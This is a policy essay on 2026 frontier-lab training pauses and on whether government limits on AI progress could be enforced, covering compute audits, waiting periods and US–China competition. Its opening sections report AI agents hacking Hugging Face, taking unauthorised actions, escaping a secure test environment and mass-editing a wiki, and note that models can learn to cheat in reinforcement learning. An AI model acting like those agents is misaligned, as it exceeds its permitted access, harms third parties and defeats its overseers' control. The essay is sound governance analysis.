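Both companies stopped some of their training after AI agents got out of control over the summer. The pauses affected pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewarded for doing them well. A model may also learn to cheat during reinforcement learning.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | Why |
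|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, announced 1 September | Its agents had taken unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Its agents had escaped again |
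| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In the same month, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that it had tightened security. Despite these changes, agents got out of a secure test environment in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it no longer gives models live internet access during frontier training and can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

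Anthropic's first pause was similar. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time the company announced the pause. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), one other leading lab had disclosed such a pause before Anthropic did.

These three pauses were responsible, but we can learn little from them about whether a lab wants the race to slow. A factory shuts down to fix a gas leak whatever its owner thinks about regulation.

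OpenAI has been less open about incidents than its requests suggest. In September Altman asked governments for common ways of reporting incidents. Earlier that month Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had acknowledged that the company had no formal policy for reporting serious ones to the public, though it was working on one. Outside researchers had also discovered that OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents taking over a German programming wiki and making more than 15,000 edits.

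### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay to pretraining is different because no incident forced it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei promised to extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. He called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese labs, so the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

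The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than this implies. OpenAI had just lost more than three weeks of some of its training. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. The rise could have had other causes, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and planned to use its computers for the next stage of their training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be very risky, because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its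 models' abilities to safety work. The pause probably did delay Anthropic, though perhaps by less than six weeks.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators would work permanently inside Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. In October, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

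OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, so it has somewhat more control than Anthropic has.

METR's November report on Anthropic shows how useful this access can be. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which no outsider could have established from public information.

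But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, in which case publishing the evidence could intensify the race. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, though, and David Sacks has questioned METR's independence. A government inspector could see the same evidence without publishing it.

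These evaluators are better placed than the Soviet whaling inspectors were, because they can tell the public what they find. But they can't stop a training run, and the companies let them in voluntarily.

### Faster progress and new models

Anthropic has called for a slowdown while its own progress has sped up. If its models improve twice as fast as before and it loses six weeks of the year, the remaining 46 weeks still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. This calculation overstates the contrast a little because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but it also understates it because a lab's other work continues during a pretraining delay.

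Both companies also kept releasing models. Within nine days in June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, called for a coordinated slowdown and launched Claude Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

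Some of their staff find this unacceptable. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and said neither was acting responsibly. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at the two companies think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei says Anthropic has recently pushed back its release schedule, so it may have held back some of these models.

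Both labs accepted limits on releases when the government imposed them. In June the White House forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models and asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI agreed to release its model in stages. Neither company had much choice, so their compliance is better evidence of the government's power than of their sincerity.

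### Could the labs just slow down?

In September, Sacks dared the labs to slow down by themselves and told them to ask for nothing in return. He thinks an approval process is unnecessary because product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives a lab a reason to prevent ordinary harm, but it works less well for the disasters the labs say they fear, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage.

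The labs reply that one company slowing alone would change little. The Trump administration makes the same argument about countries. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September that America could not pause because China would not. If that is a good reason for the United States to keep going, it also applies to a single lab.

But Amodei's strategy assumes that one company's example can matter. In his November essay, he describes a "race to the top", in which a lab adopts a safety practice, attracts talented people because of it, and pressures competitors to copy it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. OpenAI's embedded evaluators, announced two months after Anthropic's, may be an example of this race. Embedding evaluators is much easier to copy than a six-week delay, though, and Amodei admits that staying ahead to set an example also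 speeds up the field.

If Sacks is right, the labs can be expected to slow down only when they have little to lose, and to support rules that mainly burden smaller companies. If the labs are right, they can be expected to keep racing until a law binds everyone, but also to accept strict inspections and support bills that would burden them too. Both accounts fit the new models, the pauses after the summer's incidents, and the labs' support for laws as mild as SB 53.

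OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to explain if it wanted to be regulated, even given its preference for federal law. It doesn't fit Sacks's theory well either. The bill exempted cheaper models and required audits that a big lab could easily afford, so a company trying to shut out small competitors had little reason to fight it. OpenAI behaved more like an ordinary company that wanted less regulation, as most of the experts interviewed in 2024 expected.

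Anthropic's record is more consistent with a sincere request. It gave evaluators enough access to criticise its risk report, and it delayed pretraining without an incident forcing it to, which is roughly what Sacks had told it to do. A cynic could still attribute the delay to public relations just before a new Congress is seated. METR's staff could help settle the question if Anthropic let them publish how it used its computers during those six weeks.

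## Would a government limit on the pace of AI hold?

Earlier limits mostly held when cheating wasn't worthwhile and someone independent measured compliance. Whether an AI limit could meet those conditions depends on what the law limits. Anyone can see when a lab releases a model, but outsiders see only what the lab shows them of its research on the next one.

### What an inspector could measure

| What the law limits | Who could check it | Where labs would probably put their effort instead |
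|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | Use inside the lab |
| Computing power for a training run | Data centre owners, inspectors | Better algorithms |
| Share of computing power spent on improving models | Auditors with the lab's records | More chips, research relabelled as something else |
| Use of new models in AI research | Embedded evaluators, auditors with the lab's records | Older models, competitors' models |
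| Capability level | Testers with access to the model | Abilities the test misses |

Computing power is probably the easiest of the hidden quantities to count, because AI chips sit in large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Researchers who have designed possible agreements between the United States and China suggest registering the chips, capping the size of training runs and checking what the chips are used for. Checking their use is the hardest, since the same chip can train a new model, answer a customer's question or test a safety measure.

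*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an auditor might check how a lab uses its computing power. The lab would log every job, including who ran it and how many hours of chip time it took. It would then separate the jobs that could make models more capable from the rest and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, a lab uses 64% of its computing power to improve models and 19% to serve customers.

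Dean and Larsen think a determined cheat could beat this basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's total computing power, a lab with a 15% limit could use 21%, which is 40% more than the law allows.

It is harder to measure how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Only Anthropic can measure this, and code is just one part of research. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants thresholds for risky kinds of automated research, and incentives that encourage labs that cross one to move resources elsewhere. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement.

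Perplexity, the measure of capability that OpenAI suggested, is more exact but still has to be calculated carefully. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using it to compare labs, but Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. If one model keeps the word whole, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although its prediction is no better. Calculating perplexity per word would solve this.

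Labs could also cheat on a perplexity test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

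### Where the race would move

A limit on training runs would leave labs free to improve their algorithms. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. If better algorithms double what a lab gets from each chip during a year-long freeze, its first training run afterwards will achieve as much as two earlier runs on the same chips.

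Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this stored-up progress a software overhang and warns that China could steal it. Almost every limit leaves a lab with something it could use if it broke the limit. A cap on research computing leaves chips that a lab could switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models ready to use. The reward for breaking a limit therefore tends to grow the longer everyone obeys it, much as successful quotas made hot oil more profitable.

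A perplexity limit would also miss much of the training that follows pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to make them as good at AI research as the best human researchers.

A cap on the share of a lab's computing power used for research could start a race to buy chips, like the race to drill extra wells in East Texas. Under a 15% cap, a lab could add one chip to its research by buying about seven and using the other six to serve customers. A cap on the total amount of research computing would avoid this, but regulators would then have to decide how much each lab gets.

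### Fines and the power to block

California's SB 53 doesn't limit the pace of AI, but its maximum fine of $1 million gives an idea of the penalties lawmakers have accepted so far. Suppose a lab gains $500 million by using a new model two months early. If auditors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum, to make breaking the limit unprofitable on average.

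A power to block models could work better because it can take away the gain from breaking the limit, as the power to seize hot oil did. But if a lab has secretly used a new model to build its successor, blocking the new model achieves little unless the government also blocks the successor.

OpenAI's June 2026 framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI, to evaluate each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology found that CAISI would have no power to stop a release, however bad the results, and that the company could release the model if CAISI hadn't finished by a deadline.

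The deadline makes the rule depend on CAISI's staffing. Suppose each of five frontier labs releases a model every two months, and a team needs three weeks to evaluate one. That is 90 weeks of work a year, so CAISI needs two teams. If a budget cut leaves only one team, the labs could release over a third of their models before CAISI has finished evaluating them.

Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Officials would still have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable given the current science, but would rather the government made the decisions than the labs. Courts could overturn them, as judges blocked 19 Texas quota orders in a single year. A limit set as a fixed number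 of days would probably be easier to defend in court than one based on a judgement about risk.

### How long could American labs slow down?

American labs could slow down alone only until Chinese labs caught up. Amodei puts the American lead at 6–12 months at most, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the lead in research at only a few months.

Parrack argues that computing power is the more important advantage, because the United States has about nine times as much as China. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a comparable Chinese lab, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its research computing.

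Larsen and Dean (2026), in a post introducing their plan, estimate that capping research at 15% of a lab's computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. The lab in their example would cut research from 64% of its computing to 15%. Using Parrack's ratio, it would then have about 80% of the Chinese lab's research computing, assuming the Chinese lab also used 64% of its total for research. It would lose ground fairly slowly. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that American labs could hold back for longer than their lead in months.

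The calculation fails if Chinese labs can copy American work. Parrack warns that theft or distillation could wipe out much of the American lead overnight, and that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also leave China with less to steal. China might also pool its computing power while American labs remained separate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to preserve the American advantage.

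Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a separate difficulty. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that an open equivalent of a powerful model such as Anthropic's Mythos may appear while defenders are still adjusting to the original. A limit on the leading labs alone could shorten the time between the original and its open equivalent unless it also slowed the open developers.

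A longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also concludes that any such arrangement needs both countries. It describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a strategy to strengthen the company's market position. The analysis is academic work, not Chinese government policy, but it suggests that people in China may see an American request for restraint as self-interested.

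### The 60- to 90-day wait in practice

During Amodei's waiting period for a new model, a lab would keep working with its previous model, which might be only slightly worse.

Suppose that a lab's research speed depends only on the AI it may use, and that AI improvements raise this speed by a fraction *g* each month. With a wait of *w* months,

speed with the wait ÷ speed without it = 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)^*w*

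With a two-month wait, research runs at 83% of its unrestricted speed if *g* is 10%, and at 44% if *g* is 50%. The rule therefore slows labs more when AI is improving faster, which may be why Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Real research also depends on people and experiments, so the effect would be smaller.

Lifland estimates the wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5–5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence (ASI). Both estimates use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent. Lifland also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

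Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies the length of the wait by the number of models. If there are six more generations before AI gets out of control, Anthropic's own 14-day wait adds 84 days. The same calculation for a 60-day wait gives 360 days, nearly three times Gould and Bostock's result, because it assumes no progress during each wait. Even on that favourable assumption, Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is hopelessly inadequate.

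A delay of 126 days would take up about a third to two-thirds of a 6–12 month lead, so American labs could probably wait that long and stay ahead. But four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. The responsible agency could lengthen the wait, though a much longer one would again risk letting China catch up.

Lifland explains that to enforce the limit, auditors would have to check that none of the lab's internal jobs used the new model and that researchers weren't reaching it through the public product. They would also have to check that the lab wasn't using a competitor's new model, and account for all of the lab's computers, because the lab could run anything in a hidden data centre.

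Whether the limit holds also depends on its wording. Amodei's rule would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant 10% better, a lab could train three models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and end up about 30% ahead without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. It would also need to cover unfinished versions, or researchers could use a model before its training officially ended.

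Anthropic's version restricts only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so safety researchers can use a new model immediately. That is sensible, since safety work is the reason for waiting. But a tool that finds a model's mistakes can also help a lab build a better model. Dean and Larsen's stricter version would cover any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, so it would slow some safety research.

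In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a cap on research computing to a waiting period, but think the best policy would combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more as AI takes over the research.

### Which labs would benefit?

Complying with a waiting period involves few fixed costs, so it would be unusually cheap for a small company. Depending on the wording, the rule might even disadvantage the leading lab most. Suppose only models better than any already in use have to wait. The leader trains one in January but can't use it for research until March. A competitor that reaches the same level in March can start at once, so the leader loses two months of its lead. Anthropic had the top-ranked model in November, so its support for a rule worded like this would be good evidence of sincerity.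 If the law instead compared each lab's new model with that lab's previous one, every lab would have to wait and the leader would keep more of its lead.

Testing and audits are more likely to protect the big labs. The Institute for Security and Technology says OpenAI's framework would make them a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The effect depends on where the government sets the threshold and who pays, both of which the framework leaves open. The government could lower the barrier by paying for a company's first evaluation.

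The evaluator's lack of skilled staff is a bigger worry. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it evaluates. The institute notes that the government lacks the access to models, the methods and the skilled people to do this alone, though it could acquire them. Because there are only about five frontier labs, the institute thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. It also recommends giving regulators a confidential, unredacted copy of each lab's report, so the lab would not make the final decision about what to withhold.

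Government assessors could still be too lenient, as the Soviet whaling inspectors were, if the government wanted to win the race. An American agency under pressure to beat China would have a much weaker conflict of interest, because courts, Congress and the press could challenge the agency.

### Where the history may mislead

AI may change too fast for the usual methods of enforcement. Air monitoring took about six years to expose the new CFC-11, and a lab could have trained dozens of models in that time. Defining what a law covers also takes time. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents counted, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

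An AI limit could also fail even with better compliance than the oil quotas had. Texas could tolerate some hot oil as long as most operators obeyed, but if Amodei is right about the danger, one hidden training run could cause a catastrophe, and a fine afterwards would be little use.

Unlike oil operators, lab leaders say they are afraid of what their own product could become, which gives them a reason to obey a limit even when nobody is checking. But a lab that trusts its own precautions more than its competitors' might break the limit to build more powerful AI before they do.

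Chip production looks like a good chokepoint because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips. But it offers less ongoing control than the Texas state line, where every shipment of oil needed a certificate, because a chip works for years after it leaves the factory. Controls on new chips can limit how fast a lab grows, but they don't reveal what it does with the chips it has. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the owner renews a licence, which would make the chokepoint permanent. A government that wanted this would need to start early, since older chips would lack the feature.

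### Why a limit might hold, and why it might not

There are only about five frontier labs, so the government could put inspectors in all of them, although having few competitors was not enough to make limits hold in whaling. Public support could also help a law survive a change of government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans, including a majority in every political party, thought AI was developing too fast.

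Slowing down might also set the labs back less than they expect. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If a steadier pace prevented some of these setbacks, labs would have less to gain by breaking the limit.

The arguments that a limit would not hold are mostly about politics and time. The Trump administration prefers voluntary agreements, and industry groups could ask for longer deadlines and weaker inspections, as the American Petroleum Institute did with the methane rules. Meanwhile, labs would accumulate unused chips, algorithms or models. If one lab convinced the government that China was about to take the lead, the government might suspend the limit just when labs had the most to gain from breaking it.

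A short wait seems likely to hold among American labs if inspectors can see their records and the government can block any successor model built in violation of it. A limit strict enough to gain one or two years is much less likely to last unless China takes part or the American advantage in computing power is as useful as Parrack thinks.

Without a mild limit, the labs may end up with a harsher one. Leicht expects politicians to act once the speed of progress frightens them. If nobody has prepared a workable limit by then, he thinks they will close a lab or two or ban new models outright.
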